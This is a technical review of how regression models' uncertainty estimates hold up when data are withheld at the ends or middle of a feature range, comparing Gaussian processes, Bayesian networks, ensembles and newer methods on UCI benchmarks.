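Every error rose, though some only slightly. With the spectral mixture kernel, the error on kin8nm, a simulated robot arm, rose by only 7%. This is probably because the arm's eight inputs vary almost independently, so the first principal component has little more variance than any other direction. A point at its extreme is ordinary in the other seven directions. On the naval dataset, all errors round to zero, but the RBF kernel's log-likelihood fell from 9.56 to 7.22, which is consistent with a tenfold rise in errors if σ rose in proportion.

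The log-likelihoods show whether σ grew enough to match the larger errors. A model that used its test RMSE as σ for every test point would score −1.42 − log(RMSE). On the withheld ends of the Boston data, this benchmark is −3.27 for the RBF kernel, which scored −4.06. On yacht, the benchmark is −1.59 and the kernel scored −2.90. On the other five datasets in the table, the kernel came within 0.1 of the benchmark or beat it. Its σ was therefore clearly inadequate only on Boston and yacht, the two smallest datasets, although its errors grew on all seven.

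The choice of kernel mattered much more at the ends than on random splits. On yacht, the RBF and spectral mixture kernels had almost the same error on random splits, but at the ends the spectral mixture kernel's error was nearly 50% higher. The neural kernel network had the lowest error at the ends on five of the seven datasets, and on yacht it scored −0.69, compared with −2.90 for the RBF kernel. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network captured the underlying structure instead of overfitting.

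The fall on wine needs a different explanation, because the error rose by only 17%. A log-likelihood of 0.72 on random splits is far above the −0.90 that a single σ could achieve, so the model must have been extremely confident and correct about many wines. Repeated rows may be the cause, because a random split often puts one copy in training and another in the test set, where the model can repeat the answer. Sorting keeps identical rows next to each other, so a PCA split removes most of this advantage.

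These results come from a single PCA split per dataset, without standard errors. They compare the ends with a random sample and do not cover a gap in the middle.

### Why σ may be unable to rise in a gap

Foong and colleagues proved that one kind of Bayesian neural network cannot become less certain between two regions where it is confident. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Its input weights are fixed, and its output weights are random and independent of one another. The proof has five steps:

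1. The output is f(x) = Σ wᵢψ(aᵢ) + b, where aᵢ = uᵢ·x + vᵢ is the input to neuron i and ψ(a) = max(0, a).
2. Only the output weights wᵢ and the constant b are random. Because they are independent, their variances add up: Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ)ψ(aᵢ)² + Var(b).
3. Each ψ(aᵢ)² is zero until the neuron switches on, then rises as a parabola. This shape is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve.
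4. Adding convex functions, each multiplied by a variance that cannot be negative, gives another convex function.
5. Between any two inputs, the variance is therefore never higher than the larger of its values at those two inputs.

If the model's σ, excluding noise, is convex and equals 0.1 at both edges of a gap, it cannot exceed 0.1 inside the gap, however wide the gap is, but it can rise without limit outside. The same network could therefore do well on an extrapolation test and fail an interpolation test.

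An example with three neurons shows why independence is the problem. The neurons switch on at x = −1, 0 and 1, and their output weights are c, −2c and c, where c is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is c at x = 0. It is zero at x = −1 and below, where all three contributions are zero, and at x = 1 and above, where they cancel out. The output is therefore uncertain only between the edges, as it should be if the data lie at the edges. If the three weights have the same variances but are independent, the contributions don't cancel, and the output variance is 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. To fit the data at x = 1, training has to shrink the variances of the weights, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

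Foong and colleagues checked this explanation on an artificial dataset with two clusters. σ rose between the clusters when they kept the input weights fixed but let the output weights be correlated, and it did not rise when the output weights were independent.

### Results with the middle withheld

They then ran their gap splits, withholding the middle third of the data along each feature in turn. Most of the drop in performance occurred on two of the nine datasets: energy, about the energy needs of buildings, and naval, about a ship's propulsion system. The table gives average log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1.

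| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |
| Full-covariance | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |

The point estimate is an ordinary network with one set of weights and the same σ everywhere. The mean-field network did no better on naval, despite its distribution over weights. With ReLU neurons, its score there was even lower, at −1,962.

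Linearised Laplace uses the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation, including the correlations between weights, and treats the output as a linear function of the weights. The variance of its prediction is g(x)ᵀΣg(x) plus noise, where g(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. Foong and colleagues describe it as the only method that did well on the random splits and avoided catastrophic results in the gaps.

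A method can avoid catastrophic failure and still be poorly calibrated. If σ stayed at its level on the random splits, the naval scores correspond to typical errors of about 28 predicted standard deviations for the mean-field network and 7 for linearised Laplace. Either band would badly mislead an engineer who relied on it. Two other methods did better in the naval gaps: sampled Laplace, which draws weights from the same Gaussian as linearised Laplace and runs the full network with them, and the full-covariance network, which learns correlated weights directly. However, both scored much lower on the random splits, which suggests that their bands were too wide everywhere.

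The energy result probably depends on a few splits. The standard errors of the point-estimate and mean-field averages are about 60% of the averages, which is what one would expect if two or three of the eight splits failed badly by similar amounts and the rest were fine. On the seven datasets other than energy and naval, mean-field networks and linearised Laplace performed about equally well.

### More layers help less than expected

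The proof treats the input weights as fixed, whereas a mean-field network gives every weight a distribution. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) extends the proof to this case. For some lines through the input space, the variance at a point in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the gap's two ends. If σ is equal at both ends, it can be at most 41% larger in between.

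Some of these lines run parallel to one feature's axis and cross the point where that feature is zero. Standardising the data puts zero at each feature's average, so gap splits tend to withhold the region the theorem covers. For MC dropout without dropout on the inputs, the original convexity result holds everywhere.

Both limits apply only to networks with one hidden layer. With two, the same approximations can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. One neuron in the second layer can output the predicted mean while another outputs the target standard deviation, which is then multiplied by a random output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

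In practice, training didn't find such solutions. In an experiment with two clusters of data, mean-field networks and MC dropout often gave a σ between the clusters about ten times smaller than the exact result for an infinitely wide network. Adding layers did not fix this. Even when the starting weights gave a large σ between the clusters, training removed it. The training objective is therefore at least part of the cause.

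This causes problems in practice when a program uses σ to choose which data to collect. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points from the naval dataset and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the largest σ. The table gives the final RMSE for the one-layer networks and the matching Gaussian process. The labels are scaled so that always predicting their average gives an RMSE of about 1.

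| Method | Chosen by σ | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

For both approximate methods, choosing points by σ was much worse than choosing them at random. With the mean-field network, choosing by σ repeatedly selected points on the outside of the data and none from whole clusters near the centre.

The naval inputs vary mostly along a single direction, which may also explain why the dataset's gap splits are so severe. When the features rise and fall together, withholding the middle values of one feature also removes the middle values of most others, so the split resembles an interpolation test along the first principal component.

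### Later work on gap splits

One remedy is to allow correlated output weights. The neural linear model does this by using a network's last hidden layer as the inputs to an exact Bayesian linear regression. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, tested several versions on the same gap splits. They trained one version's network with a regularised form of the regression's likelihood. It scored 8.58 on the random naval splits with two layers, almost the best of all, so a developer relying on random splits would have had good reason to pick it. On the gap splits, it scored −12,295, by far the worst.

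The versions that also treated the noise level as uncertain did much better, scoring between −1.2 and −5.8 in the naval gaps. But the two-layer version that did best on naval did worse than an ordinary two-layer network in the concrete gaps, scoring −4.22 against −3.60.

Training details also had a large effect. Ober and Rasmussen's point-estimate network with one ReLU layer scored −12 in the naval gaps, while the network of the same size and type in the original study scored −886. Ober and Rasmussen searched more extensively for training settings, including regularisation strength. A very low score on these splits can therefore reflect the tuning as well as the method.

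*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) uses distance explicitly. Its method widens the prior distribution of the network's weights as a test input gets farther from the nearest training input, measured in the last hidden layer. This greatly improved the score on the naval dataset but made little difference on Boston, concrete, energy and wine, where the method often returned the same solution as before.

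Gap splits were still in use in September 2026, when Diaz-Bone and colleagues used them on eight datasets. They added a different fixed random function to each member of an ensemble, then trained the members to cancel these functions at the training points. Any disagreement left elsewhere serves as epistemic uncertainty. Two results from their tests, averaged over the datasets, point in opposite directions:

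| Method | AUROC for badly predicted gap points | Correlation of σ with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| With random ReLU networks added | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| With random waves added | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The random waves, built to resemble draws from a Gaussian process, were best at separating familiar points from badly predicted points in the gap. But the ordinary ensemble was better at ranking points by the size of their errors. The researchers estimated these errors by comparison with a network trained on the full dataset.

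Random splits remain common in the same field. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) evaluates Laplace methods on random splits of four UCI datasets, including energy. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also uses random splits and describes its uncertainty estimates as calibrated. That claim applies to test points from the same distribution as the training data.

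### Middle and ends compared

The studies by Sun and colleagues and by Ober and Rasmussen share seven datasets with random-split errors large enough to compare. The table shows each RMSE as a multiple of the random-split RMSE. The first column uses Sun and colleagues' RBF kernel, and the second uses Ober and Rasmussen's simplest one-layer neural linear model.

| Dataset | Ends withheld | Middle withheld |
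|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Concrete | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Energy | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Kin8nm | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Power | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Wine | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Yacht | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Extrapolating to the ends was harder than interpolating across the gap on six of the seven datasets, even though the gap splits withheld two and a half times as much data. The comparison is rough because the models and sorting directions differ, but it agrees with the pattern of errors that Sicking and colleagues found.

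Energy is the clear exception. A tester who ran only extrapolation tests would have missed the largest increase in the table.

### What models do without nearby data

A model's behavior away from its training data depends on its type. Far enough out, a ReLU network continues as a straight line, and random output weights make σ grow in proportion to distance. In a point-estimate network with a constant σ, the estimated uncertainty doesn't increase with distance. Tanh neurons level off, so both the prediction and the variation due to random weights flatten.

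Far from the training data, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel returns to its prior, which is its distribution before training. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights fall to zero as the kernel does. With standardised labels, the prediction returns to the average label and σ returns to its maximum. This is cautious, but σ can still be too small if the true values keep rising beyond the training range, because the errors keep growing after σ has stopped.

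An ordinary decision tree predicts the average label of the training points in the same leaf as the input. Every input beyond the outermost cut falls into the same leaf, so the prediction stays constant there. In a forest, the disagreement between trees therefore stays at its value near the edge of the data. Some newer methods attach Gaussian processes to trees for this reason.

| Model | Prediction far outside the range | σ far outside the range |
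|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with random output weights | Straight line | Grows with distance |
| Tanh network with random output weights | Constant | Constant |
| Gaussian process with RBF kernel | Average label | Prior level |
| Random forest | Constant | Constant |

A Gaussian process also shows when interpolating in a gap is easier than extrapolating past the end of the data. With one noise-free training point on each side of a gap, we can compare σ at the centre of the gap with σ outside it, at the same distance from the nearest training point. Distance is in units of the kernel's length scale, over which the correlation falls to 0.61, and σ is given as a fraction of its prior value.

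| Distance to nearest training point | σ at the centre of the gap | σ outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In a narrow gap between two training points, σ is less than half what it would be with only one of them. Once the gap is four length scales wide, the second point makes almost no difference, and interpolation is about as uncertain as extrapolation.

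Sun and colleagues removed a 60-by-80-pixel block from an image of a metal surface with a regular pattern and used Gaussian processes to restore it. The RBF kernel failed because most of the missing pixels were too far from any known ones. A periodic kernel succeeded because it could continue the pattern across the hole. The researchers called this task "texture extrapolation", although there were known pixels around the hole.

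### Interpolation along one direction only

With one input, a point is either between training points or outside their range. With several inputs, "between" usually means inside the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the training points and the straight line between any two points in the region. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points.

An inner chunk of a PCA split can easily lie outside this region. In the ten-mixture example, mixture G has a value of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Withholding it is an interpolation test because it lies between F and H on the first component. But no weighted average of the other nine mixtures gives its combination of a high first value and a mid-range second value. The same is true of mixture B, so two of the eight interpolation tests are extrapolation tests by the convex-hull definition, even with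 only two features.

The problem grows quickly with the number of features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For the year dataset, which has 90 features, that threshold is about 390 billion rows, and the dataset has 515,345. Real data don't fill a ball evenly, so this is only a rough indication.

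They also measured the effect on three image datasets, describing each image with 10 to 30 numbers. With 10 numbers, 81% to 95% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 12% to 52% did, and with 30, at most 22% did. The training sets had at least 50,000 images, while most UCI datasets have far fewer rows.

By this definition, even a random test set mostly tests extrapolation when the data have many features. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made this point, noting that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a poor guide to performance, since image models do very well on test images outside the hull.

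Others disagree about what this implies. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the relevant space has far fewer dimensions than the input. He compressed the last hidden layer of image classifiers from 128 numbers to 8 or fewer without losing accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images were inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) argues that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a space of 64 features, but that the extent of this extrapolation is limited.

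Compression can make points outside a hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues reduced the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the resulting pictures many looked surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot used a different method, an autoencoder, which learns to compress data and reconstruct them, but he too measured the hull after a nonlinear compression.

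He also found, more importantly for uncertainty tests, that a test image's distance from the training images predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull. Hull membership doesn't measure distance to the training points, since a point just outside the hull can be next to one and a point deep inside can be far from all of them. Stretching or compressing the data along any direction can also change these distances without changing which points are inside the hull.

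Interpolation in sorted splits is therefore more accurately described as interpolation along a named direction, such as the first principal component or cement content. Testers could also report how far each test point is from its nearest training point. In the ten-mixture example, this distance is 0.5 for every mixture in the inner chunks of the PCA split, including B and G, which are outside the hull. It is 1.5 for A and 1.1 for J, the two outer mixtures.

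## Do methods designed for unfamiliar inputs pass these tests?

Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs partly pass these tests. The best of them assign a larger σ to withheld ranges far more reliably than an ordinary ensemble does, both in gaps within the data and beyond its ends. There is much less evidence that the larger σ matches the size of the errors.

### Why ensemble members agree too much

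Five networks can agree on an unfamiliar input by chance, which makes the ensemble look confident. Jain and colleagues call this "uncertainty collapse". Adding more networks doesn't always fix it. In their one-dimensional example, with training points in only two short ranges, the uncertainty band was still too narrow in part of the region without data, even with 120 networks.

The usual explanation is that training steers all the ensemble members towards similar solutions. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, and these solutions differ mainly where there are no data. de Mathelin and colleagues argue that two common practices, starting from small random weights and penalising large weights during training, narrow the range of solutions found. The penalty usually improves accuracy, but it also excludes solutions with large weights that fit the training data just as well and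 may make quite different predictions away from those data. In a Bayesian network, a prior centred on zero has a similar effect. The sub-networks in MC dropout share their weights and train on the same labels, which limits how much they can differ.

W-dropout spreads its sub-networks to match the noise at the training points. The methods below instead try to raise uncertainty away from those points.

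### Rewarding disagreement on artificial inputs

Jain and colleagues' method, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), trains an ensemble to minimise

average loss on the training data − γ × average variance of the members' predictions at artificial inputs.

The artificial inputs need no labels, because the second term only rewards disagreement. MOD draws them uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs, because nobody knows where future inputs will lie and uniform sampling has the best worst case. If there are N possible inputs, any non-uniform choice gives at least one of them a probability below 1/N, and future data might consist entirely of that input.

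It also places most of its artificial inputs far from the training data. If the training data fill half the range of each of eight independent features, only 1 artificial input in 256 falls inside the region they cover. Few fall just outside it, where the test points would be in an extrapolation test on an outer chunk.

With the top 5% of labels withheld, MOD had a better NLL than an ordinary ensemble on six of nine UCI datasets. The table also shows three other methods from the same experiment, with averages over the nine datasets.

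| Method | Where it rewards disagreement | Datasets better than ordinary ensemble | Average NLL on withheld labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Nowhere | | −0.83 |
| Negative correlation | Training inputs | 6 | −0.86 |
| MOD-in | Training inputs | 7 | −0.88 |
| MOD-R | All inputs, mostly those far from the data | 6 | −0.94 |
| MOD | All inputs | 6 | −0.99 |

MOD's six wins are weak evidence that the artificial inputs help, because two methods that reward disagreement only at the training inputs won as often or more often. MOD has the best average, but 70% of its improvement comes from the Boston housing data, where its NLL was 0.57 against 1.59. Without that dataset, negative correlation would have the best average of the five. Jain and colleagues' significance tests favour MOD over each rival, but they pool the datasets so that clear wins on a few can outweigh losses on others.

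MOD also improved the NLL on ordinary test rows, from −1.54 to −1.63, so the difference between ordinary and withheld rows shrank only from 0.71 to 0.64. Some of the remaining difference may come from chance noise in the withheld labels, which does not cause MOD to raise σ.

The NLL also improved on other data, falling from 1.31 to 1.13 when photographs of the oldest 10% of people were withheld and from 0.75 to 0.72 on the strongest DNA binders.

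### Training σ where there are no data

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, use artificial inputs without an ensemble. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the mean, then leave it alone.
2. Fit a density model to the training inputs.
3. Start from points like the training inputs and move each one, step by step, towards lower density. The resulting pseudo-inputs lie just outside the data.
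4. Train a second network to predict the variance. At real inputs it learns the noise, and at pseudo-inputs it returns to a distribution chosen in advance.

Training the mean first preserves its accuracy, which earlier methods of this kind had reduced. In a toy experiment, pseudo-inputs near the data were enough to control σ farther out, so unlike MOD, the method doesn't have to cover the whole input space.

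The weakness is in the fourth step. The user chooses the level to which σ returns, and Segonne and colleagues set it to match the noise in the data. That level does not measure how wrong the mean is. In the naval gaps described earlier, a mean-field network's errors were roughly 28 times the σ that suited familiar data, so returning σ to the noise level would have helped very little.

The method was tested on 12 datasets and on a copy of each with a gap split, for 24 in total. The table shows how many times each method had the best average.

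| Score | With pseudo-inputs | Same method without them | Mean-field Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | 21 | 3 | Not applicable |
| Log-likelihood | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the predicted variance | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The training objective rewards both a good fit and closeness to the distribution chosen in advance, so it favours a method trained to return to that distribution. On log-likelihood, the method won less often with the pseudo-inputs than without them. Segonne and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable if the estimates are safer. But log-likelihood also penalises overconfidence, so extra uncertainty should improve it wherever the original σ was too small. The counts combine random and gap splits, so we can't tell from them whether the pseudo-inputs helped in the gaps and hurt elsewhere.

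### Spreading the weights as far as the data allow

de Mathelin and colleagues' method, maximum weight entropy (MaxWEnt), starts from a trained network and adds random variation to every weight. Weight k becomes w̄ₖ + φₖzₖ, where w̄ₖ is its trained value and zₖ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. Training then chooses the sizes φₖ to minimise

average training loss − λ Σ log φₖ².

The second term is proportional to the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread. The method therefore varies each weight as much as it can without ruining the fit.

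A linear model with squared error shows the effect. If aₖ² is the mean square of feature k in the training data, random variation adds Σ aₖ²φₖ² to the average loss. Setting the derivative with respect to φₖ² to zero gives

aₖ² − λ/φₖ² = 0, so φₖ² = λ/aₖ².

The variance of the prediction at an input x is then λ Σ xₖ²/aₖ². A feature at ten times its usual size contributes 100 times its usual variance. In a deep network, neurons take the place of features. Weights attached to neurons that the training data barely activate can vary widely without worsening the fit to the training data, so the predictions scatter when an unfamiliar input activates those neurons.

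This version can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the ten-mixture example, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A mixture at (1, 1) is typical and one at (1, −1) is unusual, but the formula gives both a variance of 2λ. A second version, MaxWEnt-SVD, varies the weights along the principal directions of each layer's activations. In the example, the data have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along these directions, so the typical mixture gets 2λ/1.8 = 1.1λ and the unusual one gets 2λ/0.2 = 10λ. The average variance over the training data is still 2λ.

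#### Thirteen methods on PCA splits

de Mathelin and colleagues compared 13 methods on their PCA splits of eight UCI datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for separating withheld rows from ordinary test rows, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Negative correlation | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MOD | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.76 | 0.69 |
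| Repulsive ensemble | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean-field network | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| MC dropout | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MaxWEnt | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five mean-field networks | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Five MC dropout networks | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Five MaxWEnt networks | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Five MaxWEnt-SVD networks | 0.93 | 0.87 |

An anchored ensemble ties each member's weights to a different random starting point, and a repulsive ensemble pushes the members apart during training. Neither did much better than an ordinary ensemble, and MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on only seven of the 16 tests. Five MaxWEnt-SVD networks beat the ordinary ensemble on all 16. De Mathelin and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little, but MaxWEnt-SVD's lead is too large and consistent to be luck.

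All 13 methods had a lower average score in the gap than at the ends. Several scored worse than chance on individual datasets, meaning σ was usually smaller on the withheld rows. A single mean-field network scored 0.23 in the gap of the naval dataset, and MOD scored 0.18 in the gap of the power dataset. MaxWEnt scored 0.59 in the gaps with independent weights and 0.86 with correlated weights. This difference fits Foong and colleagues' explanation for such failures, though their proof covers only shallower networks.

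The results reflect how each method's settings were chosen as well as the methods themselves. MaxWEnt used λ = 10 throughout, while most rivals with adjustable settings took the value with the best NLL on familiar validation data. By de Mathelin and colleagues' argument, that procedure favours narrow uncertainty. This difference cannot explain all of MaxWEnt's lead, because the ordinary and repulsive ensembles had no settings chosen this way and still performed much worse.

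A high AUROC is not always desirable. On the power dataset, Ober and Rasmussen found errors only 1.1 times as large in feature gaps as on random splits. Five MaxWEnt-SVD networks had an AUROC of 0.96 on that dataset's PCA gap, while the ordinary ensemble had 0.44. If errors also barely rise in the PCA gap, the ordinary ensemble's σ could be adequate despite its lower score.

#### The cost on familiar data

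Wider weight distributions also make predictions on familiar inputs less certain. In the extrapolation setting, the average NLL on ordinary test rows was −0.69 for an ordinary ensemble and −0.04 for five MaxWEnt-SVD networks. In the interpolation setting, the averages were −0.45 and −0.06, respectively.

In the extrapolation setting, intervals meant to contain 95% of the labels contained 61% with the ordinary ensemble and 82% with MaxWEnt-SVD, but the MaxWEnt-SVD intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide. A minority of very wide intervals must account for most of that average, because nearly all the labels would have fallen inside if every interval had been that wide.

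de Mathelin and colleagues reduce the cost by clipping: after training, they cap the random part of each weight. They choose the cap by NLL on familiar validation data, and it brings the average back to −0.71 and −0.45, about the same as the ordinary ensemble. They recommend running the network twice, unclipped to decide whether an input is familiar and clipped to make predictions for inputs that are.

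This procedure would probably flag the engineer's wet concrete mixture, but it would not give a useful band for it, because the clipped band is tuned to familiar mixtures and the unclipped one may be far too wide. In a one-dimensional example, MaxWEnt-SVD's uncertainty becomes very large just outside the training range. De Mathelin and colleagues regard this as correct, because the training data don't rule out a network that rises steeply there. They also object to judging such uncertainty by NLL or coverage, since a single measured label can't show whether the band includes every value consistent with the training data.

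That argument is sound for a user who knows nothing about the function, but an engineer knows that concrete does not become 50 times stronger with a little more water. Someone setting a safety margin should test the uncertainty estimates against measured strengths, and the PCA results don't include a calibration score on the withheld rows.

### A wider band everywhere

A method can also do better on unfamiliar data without detecting that the data is unfamiliar. Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi (2021), in *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, train an ensemble to maximise the probability it assigns to values within a distance ε of each label, instead of the probability density at the label. This makes σ larger, and σ grows with ε.

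Tohme and colleagues used an outlier-detection program to find the most unusual 10% of rows in each of nine UCI datasets and withheld them. With ε = 0.01 on labels scaled from 0 to 1, their method had a better NLL than an ordinary ensemble on six datasets. The largest gains were on yacht (1.83 against 3.95) and red wine (1.47 against 3.15). On random splits, its average NLL was worse on all nine, although the ordinary ensemble's figures for those splits came from an earlier paper. They attribute both results to their method's wider distribution, which gives outliers more probability and typical labels less.

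Any claim that a method detects unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a comparison with an ordinary ensemble in which every σ is multiplied by the same constant. If the scaled ensemble does as well on the withheld range, the method's extra components have not improved its calibration there.

### Methods from 2026

Recent methods have faced a mixture of splits, and their results show why growth in σ is not enough.

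*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) addresses the flat predictions of decision trees. An oblique tree splits the data on weighted sums of features. Here the weights are random, so the same input can reach different leaves on repeated predictions. Each leaf contains a Gaussian process. A gate measures how far the input lies from the centre of the leaf's training data, relative to the spread of that data. The model predicts the leaf's average label near the centre and switches smoothly to the Gaussian process farther out.

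A tree model with Gaussian processes was trained on the function y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, with all three inputs between 0 and 1. It was then tested on inputs from three ranges: 0 to 1, 0.8 to 1.5, and 1.3 to 2.0. Its average uncertainty rose from each range to the next, and in the farthest range its errors were much smaller than those of the same tree without Gaussian processes.

In that region the true labels average 9.9, compared with 3.0 in training, a difference of more than six standard deviations of the training labels. σ must therefore grow a lot if the prediction starts to flatten. Andonovikj and colleagues plot the error and σ separately and give no score for how well they match. Inside the training range, σ may also miss much of the noise in the labels, because near the centre of a leaf it includes only a small fixed variance and the disagreement between leaves.

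Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, tested a less resource-intensive ensemble whose members share most of their weights. They withheld data with the lowest or highest 2.5% of values for two important features. The table shows the result on California housing, with labels scaled from 0 to 1 and σ calculated from the average predicted variance.

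| Method | σ on familiar data | σ on withheld tails | RMSE on withheld tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| MC dropout | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The ordinary ensemble's σ grew the most, to more than three times its typical error. MC dropout's σ grew less but came closer to its much larger error. The single network, which has no epistemic term, had the best calibration when Blørstad and colleagues measured it by coverage. A few rows with huge errors or variances probably dominate the averages in the table. On the diabetes data, the epistemic uncertainty didn't change much, but this was not a failure because the errors didn't change much either.

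In a recent result on a PCA split, Feng and colleagues combined three Gaussian processes and found that σ grew as the search moved beyond the initial 70% of candidates. Again, the result doesn't show whether σ grew by the right amount.

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) takes the outer envelope of an ensemble's predicted distributions instead of averaging them, then adjusts the envelope using calibration points. After training on 40 noisy points of y = x³ between x = −4 and 4, the method produced a band that contained the observations out to x = −8 and 8. The band had to be very wide, because the true value at 8 is 512, eight times the value at 4.

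### Choosing settings without leaking the answer

Every method above has a setting, such as γ, λ or ε, that controls how fast uncertainty grows away from the training data. Validation data similar to the training data provide almost no information about the right value for this setting.

A setting can greatly change the predicted uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs while hardly affecting the validation score. In the earlier example, five networks predict a familiar concrete mixture with a noise variance of 16 and a disagreement of 0.4. Suppose a setting triples the spread of their predictions everywhere, which raises the disagreement to 3.6. If the squared errors average 16.4, the expected NLL rises by less than 0.01. Chance would usually hide that difference with 100 validation rows, though several thousand would be enough to show that the smaller spread is better. For the unfamiliar mixture,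 the same setting raises σ from 11.5 to about 32.5 MPa.

The four methods in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, like the four in de Mathelin and colleagues' toy example, differ visibly only outside the training range. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' method, which adds random functions to an ensemble, raises a similar problem. They used functions with length scales from 0.25 to 4. The length scale determines how quickly the ensemble members start to disagree again between training points, but validation rows close to those points are little help in choosing the best one.

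One way around this is to use familiar data only to limit how wide the uncertainty can be. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that does not noticeably harm predictions on validation data, although in their experiments they chose γ by validation NLL. MaxWEnt applies a similar rule during training, allowing any spread that keeps the validation NLL below a threshold. Such a rule prevents needlessly narrow uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how large σ should be. In Jain and colleagues' toy example, setting γ = 10 made the bands too wide everywhere.

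Tuning on the withheld stretch has the opposite problem. Suppose a model's σ there is about 6 MPa and its typical error is 18 MPa. Multiplying σ by three makes the two match, but only because the tester used the errors to choose the multiplier. The match doesn't show whether σ will be accurate in the next unfamiliar region. It would be easy to make this mistake with Tohme and colleagues' stock-price experiment. They trained on Google's share price from 2012 to 2016 and tested on January 2017, where the NLL was 5.19 with ε = 0.01 and 5.13 with ε = 0.1. Anyone who chooses 0.1 based on those scores needs a different month to test it.

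A milder leak affects Andonovikj and colleagues' separate benchmark of 20 datasets, which uses random splits. For each test fold, they tried two kernels and kept the one with the lower error on that same fold. The tree without Gaussian processes was scored only once per fold. If two kernels are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, keeping the better score improves the result by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. The new model won on 14 datasets, some by margins small enough for this advantage to matter.

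#### Nested splits

A nested split gives the tester unfamiliar validation data without touching the final test. For an extrapolation test on the top chunk of a PCA split, the steps are:

1. Withhold the top chunk and put it aside.
2. Standardise the remaining rows again, compute their own first principal component, and sort them by it.
3. Withhold an outer stretch of these rows as validation data.
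4. Train one model for each candidate setting on the rest, and choose the setting with the best score on the validation stretch.
5. Retrain with that setting on all the rows left after step 1.
6. Test once on the top chunk.

Sun and colleagues did something close to this when they chose a setting for one of their kernels. Feng and colleagues' prediction benchmarks are also nested, but they leave out one row at a time and repeat all the preprocessing and model selection without it. This prevents data leakage, but the omitted row is a familiar input, so the procedure doesn't select models for how well they handle a shift.

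The inner test can easily be too mild. If positions along the component follow a normal distribution, the average point in the top tenth lies 0.47 standard deviations beyond the training data. Once that tenth is gone, the average point in the next tenth lies only 0.19 beyond the data that remain, because points are denser there. To match the original distance, the tester would have to withhold more than a third of the remaining rows. The other end of the component still has its full tail, so withholding a tenth there gives a distance of 0.46. But the function may behave differently at that end, so it is safer to test both ends.

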